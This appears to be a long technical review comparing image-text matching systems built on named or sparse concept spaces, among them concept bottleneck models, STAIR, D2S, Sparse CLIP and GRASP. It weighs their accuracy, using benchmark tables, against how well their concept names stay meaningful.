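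For BLIP, FLAVA and ViLT, the training task probably made accuracy on the harder test worse. They learned to reject swapped sentences, which they could mostly do by checking the kind of object. In the harder test, the kind of object is always right, so a program that had learned to check only that would accept nearly every pair and score close to 0.5, as FLAVA's 0.505 on COCO suggests. Attributes were more useful in CLIP's training. Geng and Tang trained it in batches of 512 pairs, so with 29 equally common categories, each image would be compared with about 17 wrong sentences naming the right kind of object. This may be why CLIP did best on COCO, although it came last on GQA.

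Matchers can do much better than this on other tests of attributes. In SugarCrepe, a program is given a photograph and must pick its true caption over a slightly altered one, so guessing gives 50%. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, chose correctly 86.7% of the time when the altered caption had a different attribute, and 71.5% when attributes had been swapped. This task is easier because the program only has to compare two scores, whereas a yes/no decision on one sentence needs a cut-off that works for every picture. Still, the results suggest that the near-chance scores in the Cornell test come more from its labels, training and cut-offs than from any general limit on matching. The Cornell test could also have avoided a cut-off by asking which of two sentences scores higher.

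### Alignment before joint training

Geng and Tang also tested how well the outputs for images and sentences agree before the two networks train together. The concept system scored 0.954, and CLIP without further training scored 0.767. The concept system had a head start in this comparison, because both of its networks had already trained on labels from these datasets and its text network had trained on sentences with the same template. CLIP had trained on neither. After fine-tuning, CLIP reached 0.970 and FLAVA 0.985, both above the concept system's initial score.

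The 0.954 still shows that the two networks' agreement must come from the concept labels they share, because neither network had trained on pictures paired with sentences. The system is therefore useful to someone who has labelled pictures and labelled sentences but no pairs.

The boxes may not be necessary. Two ordinary classifiers, one for images and one for sentences, trained on the same labels would also tend to give similar outputs for the same object, and a program could compare those outputs concept by concept. The image classifier in the first table is half of this pair, and the text classifier should be easy to build because the sentences just list the labels. Comparing the pair with the boxes would show how much the boxes contribute to alignment beyond the labels themselves.

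The multilingual test on the project page covers four languages. To add one, Geng and Tang train only a new text network and leave the concept boxes unchanged. The consistent results support their claim that new kinds of input are easy to add, but the sentences follow templates and use a short vocabulary, so a network has to learn little more than the new language's word for each concept.

### Questions about CLEVR scenes

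In the question-answering test, a detector cuts out each object in a CLEVR scene and records its position. The image network then maps each object to a box. Another network translates the question into a short program. For "What is the color of the cylinder object?", the program selects the cylinders, checks that there is only one, and looks up its colour.

The concept system answered 96.5% of the CLEVR questions correctly. People scored 92.6% in an earlier study, and NS-VQA, the best system in the comparison, scored 99.8%.

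Readability probably doesn't explain this gap, because NS-VQA is readable too. NS-VQA, which Kexin Yi and colleagues introduced in 2018, converts each scene into a table of every object's shape, colour, material, size and position, then runs a program on the table. It also had training specific to this task, whereas Geng and Tang reused their image network and concept space unchanged. They also left the network that translates questions unchanged after its initial training. Some of the errors probably come from that network or from the detector, since the image network recognises CLEVR attributes with an accuracy of 0.999, which would give about a 1% chance of misreading at least one object in a scene of ten.

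### Old rivals and missing tests

The four matchers used for comparison were already several years old when the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. On COCO retrieval, the largest SigLIP 2 model beats the larger CLIP model by 16 to 20 points. Nobody has run SigLIP 2 on the Cornell tests. The simple swapped sentences leave little room for improvement on CLEVR, but there is more room on GQA, so the gap between the concept system and the best current matchers could be larger than the gap between it and CLIP.

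There is less evidence for the claim about transparency than for the claim about accuracy. Geng and Tang show that a user can query the concept space and get sensible probabilities, but none of their experiments measured whether people understood the matches better. A simple study could give one group of participants the concept probabilities for some wrongly rejected pairs and another group only CLIP's scores, then ask both to identify what went wrong. The lack of such a study is more noticeable because Geng and Tang describe their main contribution on the project page as a reusable and interpretable system rather than a small gain on one benchmark.

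All of these results come from a single laboratory, and no other group appears to have published a replication. As of June 2026, the website of the first author, Geng, doesn't list a follow-up on matching. Geng describes a newer project there, Dirichlet Concept Diffusion Models, which learns visual concepts while training an image generator. It uses no labels or captions, so a person would have to work out afterwards what each concept stands for.

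## Scoring a match by adding up named concepts

Geng and Tang's match score contains no concepts, so a person has to query concept probabilities separately to work out why a pair scored as it did. The other main design puts the concepts into the score itself. The image and the sentence each become a list with one number per named concept, and the program multiplies the two numbers for each concept and adds up the products:

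$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{K} u_i v_i$$

Here K is the number of concepts, uᵢ measures how strongly the image shows concept i, and vᵢ measures how strongly the sentence expresses it. Suppose the picture of the cylinder has 0.9 for "yellow", 0.8 for "cylinder", 0.4 for "rubber" and 0.5 for "metal", and its sentence has 1 for the first three and 0 for "metal". The score is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1, and "rubber" adds the least of the three concepts in the sentence.

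CLIP's cosine is also a sum of products, but its terms change when the axes rotate. In the shared concept space, the named concepts fix the axes, so the score can be split up in only one way.

### Concept detectors in 2015

*Automatic Concept Discovery from Parallel Text and Visual Corpora* (Sun, Gan and Nevatia, 2015) scored matches this way six years before CLIP. Its vocabulary came from the captions of Flickr 8k, a collection of 8,000 photographs with five captions each. A parser extracted single words and grammatical pairs such as "ride horse", and the researchers kept the 5,309 terms that occurred often enough. They then trained a simple classifier for each term and dropped those whose classifiers performed poorly, which left 2,877. They kept "play tennis" but dropped "play", which is too abstract to have a consistent look. They grouped the remaining terms by similarity in appearance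 and meaning into 1,200 concepts.

The grouping made some names less precise. One concept combined "jersey", "red jersey" and "orange jersey", so a high value for it doesn't indicate the colour. Another combined "German" with "German Shepherd", because the two always occurred together in the captions.

A sentence gets 1 for a concept if one of its words or phrases nearly matches one of the concept's terms, and 0 otherwise. The program then reduces the weight of concepts that appear in most captions, such as "person". For an image, a trained classifier gives each concept a value between −1 and 1. Because values can be negative, a sentence that mentions a horse loses points when the picture has none. If all the values were positive, every extra concept in a sentence would raise its score, and long sentences would tend to win.

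In 2015, this method was at least as accurate as existing joint embeddings. On Flickr 8k, it ranked a correct sentence first for 18.7% of images and the correct image first for 16.7% of sentences. The best joint embedding in the comparison scored 18.0% and 12.5%. The concept method also scored higher on Flickr30k. But these joint embeddings learned from thousands of captioned photographs, while CLIP later learned from 400 million image-text pairs.

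Sun and colleagues said the method works only if the vocabulary covers what the queries mention and the detectors are good enough to find it in pictures. They tested several vocabularies on 1,000 COCO photographs, including NEIL, a hand-picked list of 2,702 concepts.

| Vocabulary | Image to sentence (R@1) | Sentence to image (R@1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr 8k concepts | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 2.5 | 1.6 |
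| NEIL, original detectors | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| NEIL, retrained detectors | 1.4 | 3.7 |

The retrained NEIL detectors used the same image features and photographs as the Flickr 8k concepts. Retraining helped, so weak detectors were part of the problem, but most of the gap remained, which points to missing concepts. A longer list isn't necessarily better. LEVAN, another vocabulary in the test, has 113,983 concepts derived from 305 hand-picked ones, and it reached at most 2.6 even after retraining. The Flickr 8k concepts also had gaps. For example, they didn't include "giraffe" because no caption mentioned one.

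### The same encoders with and without names

Sun and colleagues' system differed from its rivals in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names. *Dual Encoding for Video Retrieval by Text* (2020) comes closer to isolating it, because it trains the same encoders with different spaces on top. It provides a control that the Cornell matching tests lack, though for video clips instead of pictures. The named space has 512 coordinates, one for each of the most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives in the training sentences. To score a match, the system adds up the smaller of the video's and the sentence's values for each concept and divides by the sum of the larger ones, instead of summing products.

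| Space | Text to video (R@1) | Video to text (R@1) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 named coordinates | 9.9 | 17.9 |
| 1,536 unnamed coordinates | 11.0 | 19.7 |
| Both, with the scores combined | 11.6 | 22.5 |

Using only named coordinates loses about a tenth of the correct answers. Some of that loss may come from having fewer coordinates, but increasing the unnamed space from 1,536 to 2,048 coordinates didn't improve text-to-video search. Combining named and unnamed coordinates does best, but the resulting score is only partly readable. The readable part can still help explain a mistake. For a query about a beach ball, the concept values put too much weight on "beach". The top two results showed people at the beach, and the correct video ranked 32nd.

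In *SHARCS*, Dominici, Magister and colleagues (2023) learned a shared concept space without starting from a vocabulary. They trained encoders whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, with a loss that pulls together the outputs for a matching image and text. The learned concepts have no names, so a person has to infer their meaning from typical training examples. A further network makes the final decision, so there is no sum of named terms to read. On CLEVR-style pictures and captions, the system judged 90.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 90.1% for a version without the shared space. The concepts were only loosely tied to visible properties. When they used the shared space to retrieve a picture from a sentence, or the reverse, the colours agreed in at most about 30% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing among CLEVR's eight colours.

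### Adding named coordinates to CLIP

The Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model of Shi and colleagues returns to named concepts. It adds one trained layer to each of CLIP's unchanged encoders, and each layer turns a CLIP vector into one value per concept.

The vocabulary depends on the task. For a known set of classes, a language model (GPT-3.5) lists each class's important features, usual surroundings and broader categories. A filter then removes long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to a class name, because repeating the name wouldn't explain the match. This leaves 4,751 concepts for ImageNet and 370 for CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The lists vary between runs. Five vocabularies generated for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an average overlap of 0.48, where 1 means identical. For arbitrary images and texts, Shi and colleagues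 use SpLiCE's 15,000 words and phrases.

Training requires a target value for every concept. For images, the targets come from OWLv2, an object detector that accepts any phrase as a query. The program queries the detector with the concepts listed for the image's class and sets the target to 1 for each concept the detector finds with enough confidence. All other concepts get 0, even those the program never queried. In a check of 151 images, people agreed with 90.7% of the detector's positive labels. They also checked a sample of unqueried concepts that had high values in the trained model and found 72.9% of them present, so some of the zeros are wrong. The Cornell system's training on photographs has the same flaw.

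Leaving the unqueried concepts out of the loss lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 81.9% to 81.4%. Shi and colleagues recommend leaving them out when labels are incomplete, although their main results treat them as zeros.

A separate language model measures how similar a text is to each concept, so the targets are graded. A text about a popsicle can have a moderate value for "freezer" even if it never mentions a freezer.

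Two losses train the layers. The concept loss compares each layer's output with its targets, using cross-entropy for images and cosine similarity for texts. The task loss compares an image's scores with all the candidate texts and is large when the correct text gets a low share. The total is

$$L = 0.8\,L_{concept} + 0.2\,L_{task}$$

The task loss alone would give the layers no reason to keep the "rubber" coordinate tied to rubber.

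The match score, apart from a scale factor that is the same for every pair, is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 5}} u_i^+ v_i^+}{\|u^+\|\,\|v^+\|}$$

The plus signs mean that the program sets negative values to zero. It then multiplies the remaining values concept by concept and keeps only the five largest products, which can involve different concepts for each pair.

Shi and colleagues remove negative values partly because their meaning is unclear. A negative value for "metal" might mean that the object isn't metal or that metal is irrelevant. Two negative values also have a positive product, so if the image and the sentence both had −0.5 for "metal", the concept would add 0.25 to the score as if they had it in common. Sun and colleagues needed negative values to keep long sentences from having an advantage. Shi and colleagues get a similar effect by dividing by the lengths of the vectors,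 because every extra concept in a sentence makes its vector longer.

In an ablation of an earlier version, removing negatives raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.1% and made the image vectors much sparser. With each vector scaled to length 1, the sum of its absolute values fell from 59.5 to 2.4. This sum is √k for a vector with k equal nonzero values, so the drop is like going from about 3,500 active concepts to about six.

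The five products add up exactly to the score, so the arithmetic is easy to check. But the lengths in the denominator depend on every positive concept, including those the program doesn't display, so two pairs with the same five products before division can get different scores.

### Working through a match

In a published search for a crane, the sentence has a value of 0.1377 for the concept "cranes" and the image has 0.3398. The program has already divided these values by the lengths of the vectors, so the concept adds 0.1377 × 0.3398 = 0.0468 to the score, and other concepts contribute in the same way. For the query "The image shows crane", Shi and colleagues list "cranes", "helicopter" and "blue bird" as the most relevant concepts, a mixture that fits because "crane" can mean a machine or a bird. For a query about a machine crane, the second and third concepts become "press machine" and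 "construction site".

These examples use the general vocabulary and the zero-shot mode, which adds up all the positive products instead of the top five. Shi and colleagues dropped the limit of five in this mode to save computation, but this leaves the reader with many more products to read for each score. For "Give me an apple", the sentence's highest value is 0.1479. Since the squares of all its values add up to 1, at least 46 concepts must have positive values (1/0.1479² ≈ 45.7). The three largest contributions for the retrieved picture are 0.0259 for "green apple", 0.0211 for "fruit" and 0.0133 for "fruit basket", and there may be an unknown number of smaller ones.

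The version trained on ImageNet is easier to check because it is limited to five concepts. For a query about "crane, the machine", the concept "rig" has a value of 0.26 in the sentence and 0.65 in the image, so it contributes 0.26 × 0.65 = 0.17. "A construction site" contributes 0.24 × 0.52 = 0.12. The other three concepts ("extends over water", "weights" and "attached to a long shaft") add 0.09, for a total of 0.38. A user can see that almost a third of the score comes from the surroundings, so a similar crane in an empty field might score lower.

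The list can also show a confusion even when the result is correct. For "Apple, the device", the largest contribution is 0.0385 from "iphone", but "green apple" still adds 0.0140.

### Accuracy compared with CLIP

Shi and colleagues compared their model with CLIP in two settings. In the first, they trained the concept layers on each dataset and compared the result with an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. The concept model's accuracy was 3.94 percentage points lower on average over seven datasets. On ImageNet, it was about 82%, compared with 83.9% for the linear classifier.

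In the zero-shot setting, they trained the concept layers once, on a general collection of web images and captions called CC12M, and tested them on the same seven datasets without further training. The average loss was 9.84 points:

| Dataset | CLIP | Concept model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 broad classes) | 96.2 | 95.3 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 77.9 | 75.7 | 2.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.3 | 50.2 | 5.1 |
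| Food-101 (dishes) | 92.9 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 75.3 | 66.1 | 9.2 |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 93.5 | 76.6 | 16.9 |
| CUB (bird species) | 62.3 | 36.3 | 26.0 |

Two older concept models scored lower than this one on every dataset in the same setting. Its accuracy losses are therefore small by the standards of the field, but still large for anyone who needs to tell birds or dog breeds apart.

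The losses on birds and pets suggest that Sun and colleagues' first condition still applies. Shi and colleagues also suspect that their general vocabulary lacks the attributes that distinguish bird species. Tests with smaller vocabularies support this. When they trained on CUB, accuracy rose from 60.2% with 200 of its dedicated concepts to 76.5% with all 370. On ImageNet, it rose only from 80.4% with 2,000 concepts to 81.7% with 4,751. Even a vocabulary made for birds may therefore be too small.

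In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the concept layers on unlabelled pictures from each dataset, using CLIP's own predictions as labels. Accuracy on birds was 61.7%, almost the same as CLIP's 62.3%, so named coordinates can evidently carry enough information to separate bird species when the training pictures show birds. But accuracy on textures fell from 55.3% to 34.7%.

Retrieval losses depend on the direction of the search:

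| Test (R@1) | CLIP | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, finding images | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Flickr30k, finding texts | 85.3 | 71.7 |
| COCO, finding images | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| COCO, finding texts | 56.3 | 41.9 |

R@1 falls by 3 to 4 points for finding images and by about 14 for finding texts. The abstract gives smaller losses, about 2.5 and 9.2 points, because it averages R@1 with two easier measures that accept a correct answer anywhere in the top five or ten. The larger loss in finding texts suggests that the text layer is the weaker of the two. A sentence whose concept values are generally too high can beat the right one when the program ranks sentences for one picture. When it ranks pictures for one sentence, the same error affects every picture, so it matters much less.

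The concept layers also work on encoders newer than CLIP. Adding them to SigLIP 2, a stronger model, with training on each dataset, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 87.1% to 85.7% and bird accuracy from 83.7% to 77.8%. The average loss over all seven datasets was about 1 point, compared with 3.94 for CLIP.

### The headline gain

The abstract also reports a gain of 23.28 points, measured against four older concept bottleneck models rather than CLIP. Shi and colleagues tested these models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CUB, limiting each class's score to an average of five concepts.

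The limit comes from *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024). The paper proves that a linear classifier can reach full accuracy even with random, untrained concepts if there are at least as many concepts as coordinates in the image vector. High accuracy with thousands of concepts is therefore poor evidence that the concepts match their names, and a limit makes the comparison more informative.

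Under this limit, the new model averages about 71.1% over the four datasets. The older models average 68.6% (VLG-CBM), 56.2%, 47.4% and 18.9%. The gain of 23.28 points is over the mean of these four, and the gain over the best of them is 2.48 points. LM4CV has the lowest average. It uses all its concepts for every class, so it can meet the limit only by having five concepts in total. Five concepts can't separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and LM4CV's accuracy on that dataset was 3.8%. Without LM4CV, the gain over the mean would be 13.7 points.

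An earlier workshop version of the paper reported an improvement of up to 51.26 points over LM4CV. The new model's lead over VLG-CBM there came entirely from ImageNet (70.2% against 59.7%), and VLG-CBM was slightly better on the other three datasets.

### One projection for images and texts

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, get closer to CLIP's accuracy with a simpler version of the same design, called EZPC. Instead of two layers, they train a single matrix A with one column per concept and apply it to both the image vector v and the text vector t. The score is

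$$S = (vA)\cdot(tA) = v\,AA^{\top}t^{\top}$$

Each column starts as CLIP's text vector for the concept's name. One loss keeps the columns close to those vectors, and another keeps the predictions close to CLIP's. On four datasets, a combined measure of accuracy on classes seen and unseen in training stayed within about 1 point of CLIP's. On the full ImageNet, it fell from 53.0 to 48.1. When Ozdemir and colleagues trained the matrix on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on CUB, a dataset of birds, accuracy fell only from 47.1% to 46.1%. A sum over named concepts can therefore be nearly as accurate as CLIP on birds, so the 26-point loss in Shi and colleagues' zero-shot test must have another cause, such as the vocabulary, the removal of negative values or the stricter training of the concepts.

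The formula also suggests why EZPC stays so close to CLIP. When there are more concepts than coordinates in CLIP's vectors, the product of A and its transpose can be a multiple of the identity matrix. The score is then CLIP's cosine times a constant, whatever concepts the columns are named after. The loss that holds the columns near their starting points limits this freedom, but Ozdemir and colleagues had to choose its weight. When they gave the match with CLIP 100 times as much weight, the combined accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 68.2 to 69.2, almost equal to CLIP's 69.3, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top contributions. Some appeared even at the original setting, such as "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs) in the explanation for the cardinal, a red bird.

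## Sparse retrieval spaces and the cost of keeping names true

Some search systems use a language model's whole word list as the concept space. Researchers have trained them with and without protecting the words' meanings, which makes the trade-off seen in EZPC, between accuracy and meaningful names, easier to measure.

### A word list as the concept space

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *STAIR*, describe a dual encoder from Apple whose vectors have 30,522 coordinates, one for each entry in BERT's word list. An entry is a word or a fragment of one. Each encoder divides its input into positions (patches of the image or pieces of the text) and scores every entry at every position. If s is the score of entry j at position p, the value of coordinate j is

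$$z_j = \log\big(1 + \max(0,\ \max_p s_{p,j})\big)$$

The program keeps the entry's highest score over all positions, or zero if that score is negative. The logarithm prevents a few very large values from dominating. The match score is a cosine, as in CLIP, but each of its terms corresponds to a word.

A penalty pushes most values to zero. It squares each word's average value over a batch, so it falls most heavily on words that are active in almost every input. The zeros are mainly useful for search, because a search engine can store an inverted index, which lists the matching images for each word, and look up only the lists for the words active in the query.

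Chen and colleagues trained STAIR and a CLIP model of the same design on the same 1.1 billion image-text pairs. On COCO, STAIR's R@1 was 41.1 for finding images and 57.7 for finding texts, compared with 36.2 and 53.4 for CLIP. Doubling CLIP's batch size raised its scores to 39.0 and 57.4 and put it ahead of STAIR on ImageNet (68.3% against 65.6%). STAIR is therefore roughly as accurate as CLIP, a strong result for a model whose vectors are made of words.

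### How a word loses its meaning

STAIR's words keep their meanings only because of how it was trained. Chen and colleagues trained another version with just the matching loss and the sparsity penalty. It matched images and texts almost as well, but its words did not have their usual meanings. Pictures of teddy bears activated "eminent" and "nottingham" most strongly, and "clue" came to stand for skiing.

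To measure this drift, they ranked all 30,522 entries by their value for each ImageNet picture and checked where the picture's class name came.

| Training | COCO, finding images (R@1) | COCO, finding texts (R@1) | ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | Class name ranked first | Class name in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching loss and sparsity only | 40.5 | 57.7 | 64.0 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Full procedure | 41.1 | 57.7 | 65.6 | 32.9% | 87.7% |

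A random set of 100 entries would contain any particular one 0.3% of the time, so the first version's labels are close to meaningless, a failure that an accuracy score can't reveal. Even ordinary CLIP does better. When Chen and colleagues compared its image vectors with its text vectors for the same 30,522 entries, the class name ranked first for 13.7% of pictures.

The matching loss allows drift because, like CLIP's, it depends only on cosines. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes how such losses leave the vectors free to rotate. Requiring values of zero or more removes most of that freedom, since most rotations would make some values negative. But both encoders could still swap two coordinates without changing any score, for example by using "nottingham" for teddy bears and "teddy" for Nottingham. Non-negative values can therefore help give a coordinate a clear meaning,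 but something else has to make that meaning match the coordinate's label. Chen and colleagues linked each coordinate to the text encoder's own vector for the word, but this alone wasn't enough.

Words that have drifted from their usual meanings can carry useful information. In *Understanding Wacky Weights*, Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026) studied SPLADE, the family of text-only search models on which Chen and colleagues based much of STAIR. They looked for words that SPLADE adds to a query but that hardly matter in the documents it finds. Removing many of these words from SPLADE's third version hurt search clearly more than removing the same number of randomly chosen added words. Some seem to represent broad topics, so "Pedro", for example, could stand for ideas related to Latin America.

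Models with about 50,000 entries had more of these odd words than models with 30,000, perhaps because a longer list has more spare entries. Polyakov and colleagues also tried a different sparsity penalty, which limits the total activity of each input instead of the average use of each word. It reduced the number of odd words and hardly changed search quality on the main test (0.338 against 0.342, where 1 is perfect).

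The odd words mattered mainly on the collection used for training. On nine of ten other collections, removing them did no more harm than removing random added words. Some of the accuracy gained from drift may therefore not carry over to new data. If image-text systems behave the same way, tests on COCO or Flickr30k will overstate the accuracy lost by keeping names true whenever the system was also trained on that collection, as most of the systems below were.

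### Holding the words in place

The full STAIR procedure has three stages. In the first, the program sets a text's value for a word to zero unless the text contains that word. If the text is "There is a small, yellow, rubber cylinder", the image encoder can raise the matching score only by activating "yellow", "rubber" and the other words in the sentence. In the second stage, the image encoder stays fixed and the text encoder may add other words, but it has to match image representations in which words already have their normal meanings. In the third, both encoders train together at a tenth of the earlier learning rate.

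The third stage has no loss term to keep the names true. They probably stay true because training starts from a good position and moves slowly, so longer training might let them drift again. The full procedure does not reduce accuracy, but it takes 1.2 million training steps, twice as many as the version that drifted. With equal training, that version might have been more accurate.

Some labels are still poor after all three stages. Many pictures activate "https", because web captions often contain it. The list has no entry for "German Shepherd", only separate entries for "German" and "Shepherd", which usually mean something else.

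Chen and colleagues also tried searching without the text encoder, giving every query word the same weight. R@1 for finding images on COCO fell from 41.1 to 21.0. About half of STAIR's accuracy therefore depends on how the text encoder weights the words and which ones it adds, so a user who sees only the query can't work out why an image matched.

*Multimodal Learned Sparse Retrieval with Probabilistic Expansion Control* (Nguyen, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) measured more directly how much accuracy is lost by keeping names true. Its method, D2S, leaves the encoders of an existing matcher, either ALBEF or the similar BLIP, unchanged and trains only a small network to convert their vectors into word values, using the original matcher's scores as targets. Training takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

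To prevent drift, D2S randomly chooses for each batch whether captions may activate words they don't contain. The probability of allowing this rises from zero to one by the last pass through the data. The table shows the results for BLIP, including runs where Nguyen and colleagues never or always allowed extra words. The search results are R@1 for finding images, and the last two columns are for Flickr30k.

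| Extra words during training | COCO | Flickr30k | Share of a caption's top 20 words that it contains | Active words shared by an average image and caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 47.2 | 72.3 | not reported | about 3 |
| Increasingly often | 54.7 | 79.9 | 18.3% | 40 |
| Always | 55.9 | 81.4 | 3.2% | 213 |
| BLIP's original vectors | 57.3 | 83.2 | – | – |

Controlling the extra words lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on COCO and 1.5 on Flickr30k, but it raises the average number of caption words in the top 20 from fewer than one to three or four. This measure doesn't count synonyms, so it understates how well the words fit.

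One example, from versions with a stronger sparsity penalty, pairs a picture with a caption about dogs in the front seats of a car. With control, the top words for both the picture and the caption included "dog", "car" and "puppy". Without control, they included "stood", "forest", "national" and "electric". The picture and caption could still match because they shared words, but a reader could not tell from those words why they matched.

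Even the loss of 1.2 to 1.5 points may not come entirely from keeping the names true. In the uncontrolled version, an average image and caption share five times as many active words, so each score can be based on much more information. A fairer comparison would use a version with equally few active words but no protection for their meanings.

D2S's search times also weaken the practical argument for sparse vectors. On a collection of 123,000 images, finding the ten best matches took 0.08 milliseconds with BLIP's original vectors and 157 milliseconds with an inverted index of D2S words. Without extra words, the index took 2.2 milliseconds. Word lists still appeal to builders of large search systems. *Stellar* (2026), for example, describes a document search system that uses a language model's word list as an efficient first filter.

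### Finding the names after training

Sparse CLIP avoids drift from a fixed label by having no labels during training. Qin and colleagues replaced CLIP's negative values with zero and widened its vector from 768 to 55,296 coordinates. In small trials, removing negative values alone lowered accuracy, and widening alone didn't help.

They also tried forcing sparsity by adding a penalty or by keeping only the 512 largest values. Both methods made the vectors sparse from the start of training and gave lower accuracy. Removing negative values lets sparsity develop gradually, which may give the network more freedom to learn early on.

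The maximum scale factor in CLIP's loss controlled how sparse the vectors became. Lowering it from 50 to 40 reduced the share of active coordinates from about 0.66% (some 365 per input) to 0.47% (about 260). Qin and colleagues have no complete explanation for this effect.

They compared both versions with a dense twin, an ordinary CLIP model whose coordinates are all active:

| Test | Dense twin | Sparse CLIP, 0.66% active | Sparse CLIP, 0.47% active |
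|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six classification tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| COCO, finding images (R@1) | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| COCO, finding texts (R@1) | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The gain in average classification accuracy depends on a single test, ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs on which accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.9%. Across the other five tests, the less sparse version averages 76.4% and the dense twin 76.6%. Sparse CLIP is about as good as ordinary CLIP at classification, but the evidence that it is better is weak.

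Its retrieval scores are clearly lower. Qin and colleagues suggest that sparsity and the lower scale factor make the model focus on the main subject of a picture, whereas COCO captions usually mention several things. The sparser version's scores drop more, and both versions beat the dense twin at classifying single objects inside marked boxes, both of which fit this explanation. But Qin and colleagues didn't test it directly, for example by comparing captions that mention one object with captions that mention several.

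The extra coordinates also give the image encoder 14% more parameters. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the gains, so the classification scores don't isolate the effect of sparsity. The drop in retrieval performance is more striking given the extra parameters, since a larger model would normally do better.

To name a coordinate, Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words and 80,000 pictures through the trained model and noted which activated it most. They found coordinates for "dog", "cat" and "David Beckham", and most coordinates responded to both images and text, unlike those of the autoencoders trained on finished CLIP models. They report that words and pictures agreed well for most coordinates but give no figure comparable to STAIR's 32.9%.

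These names describe only one finished model. During training, one coordinate's meaning changed from goatees to Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham, so a name from an early stage would have been wrong later. A user also can't choose the vocabulary in advance. If no coordinate responds to rubber, the explanation can't include it.

### Adding named values to a dense score

Other researchers keep a joint embedding and add a score based on words or concepts. SDLBT, from *Sparse and Dense Retrievers Learn Better Together* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), computes a dense score from ALBEF's or BLIP's vectors and a sparse score from word values. It uses a weighted sum of the two as a training target for both. Unlike D2S, SDLBT also trains the last layer of each encoder, so its word values aren't limited to what the original vectors contain.

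With BLIP, image retrieval using the words alone reached an R@1 of 57.6 on COCO and 82.0 on Flickr30k, compared with 57.0 and 83.2 for the original model. Using words no longer lowers accuracy much here, but the words may not mean much, because SDLBT starts the coordinates from the text encoder's word vectors and its loss doesn't keep them there. Song and colleagues report accuracy and the computation required, but don't report whether the words fit the pictures.

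In *Concepts Complement Dense Semantics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at SDLBT's strongest coordinates for one picture and found word fragments such as "tu" and "lan". Their method, GRASP, uses a shorter list of concepts and trains every coordinate to respond to its name.

GRASP builds its list of concepts from the training data. A language model reads each image with its captions and one machine-written description, and extracts triplets such as "man, leaning on, fence". GRASP groups similar phrases, and the language model then removes meaningless ones and merges exact synonyms. This leaves 4,046 concepts on Flickr30k (2,964 things and 1,082 relations) and 9,771 on COCO.

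Every training image and text gets a target of 1 for each concept in its triplets and 0 for the rest. A separate yes/no loss for each concept then trains the coordinates to match these targets. The final score is

$$S = S_{dense} + 0.1\,S_{concepts}$$

The table gives R@1 for image retrieval, with ALBEF as the starting model. Kim and colleagues reran the older methods under the same conditions, so the figures differ from those in the original papers.

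| System | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Dense vectors, trained normally | 79.65 | 54.65 |
| STAIR's words alone | 74.98 | 49.76 |
| D2S words alone | 75.94 | 51.31 |
| SDLBT's words alone | 78.61 | 52.97 |
| GRASP, concepts alone | 26.10 | 10.61 |
| GRASP, dense vectors alone | 79.75 | 54.49 |
| GRASP, combined | 80.81 | 55.47 |

On Flickr30k, GRASP's concepts alone find the right image for about a quarter of the captions, while the older word lists find it for about three quarters. This gap reflects differences in training and vocabulary, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making concepts readable. The concept score had no contrastive loss of its own, so it was trained mainly to name what is in each picture rather than to tell similar pictures apart. GRASP's concept list is also much shorter than BERT's word list. The language model was instructed to reduce things to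 basic nouns, so "a small, yellow, rubber cylinder" might become just "cylinder".

The missing experiment is to train the same 4,046 grounded concepts with a contrastive loss as well. Results from other systems suggest that the concepts would then perform much better. STAIR kept its words meaningful with no measurable drop in accuracy, and the Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model, which is trained for both naming and matching, lost only 3 to 4 points in image retrieval.

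Kim and colleagues did test the reverse case, removing the grounding but keeping the short list. The accuracy figures are for the combined scores on Flickr30k:

| Coordinates | Grounded | R@1 | Active for a text | Active for an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,522 words (SDLBT) | No | 78.61 | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| 4,046 concepts | No | 78.91 | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| 4,046 concepts | Yes | 80.81 | 0.5% | 4.6% |

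The first two rows are closer in active coordinates than in percentages. SDLBT has about 1,800 active coordinates for a text, and the ungrounded concept list has about 1,400, despite having less than a seventh as many coordinates in total. This suggests that the network uses the coordinates as general storage, whatever their names are. With grounding, the number of active coordinates drops to about 20.

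About 190 concepts remain active for an image, although the training targets mark at most about 30. Some of the extra concepts may be reasonable, such as "street" for a picture of traffic, but some are probably wrong. Kim and colleagues show a few well-chosen concepts, including "jersey" and "leaning", but don't report how often the active concepts are correct.

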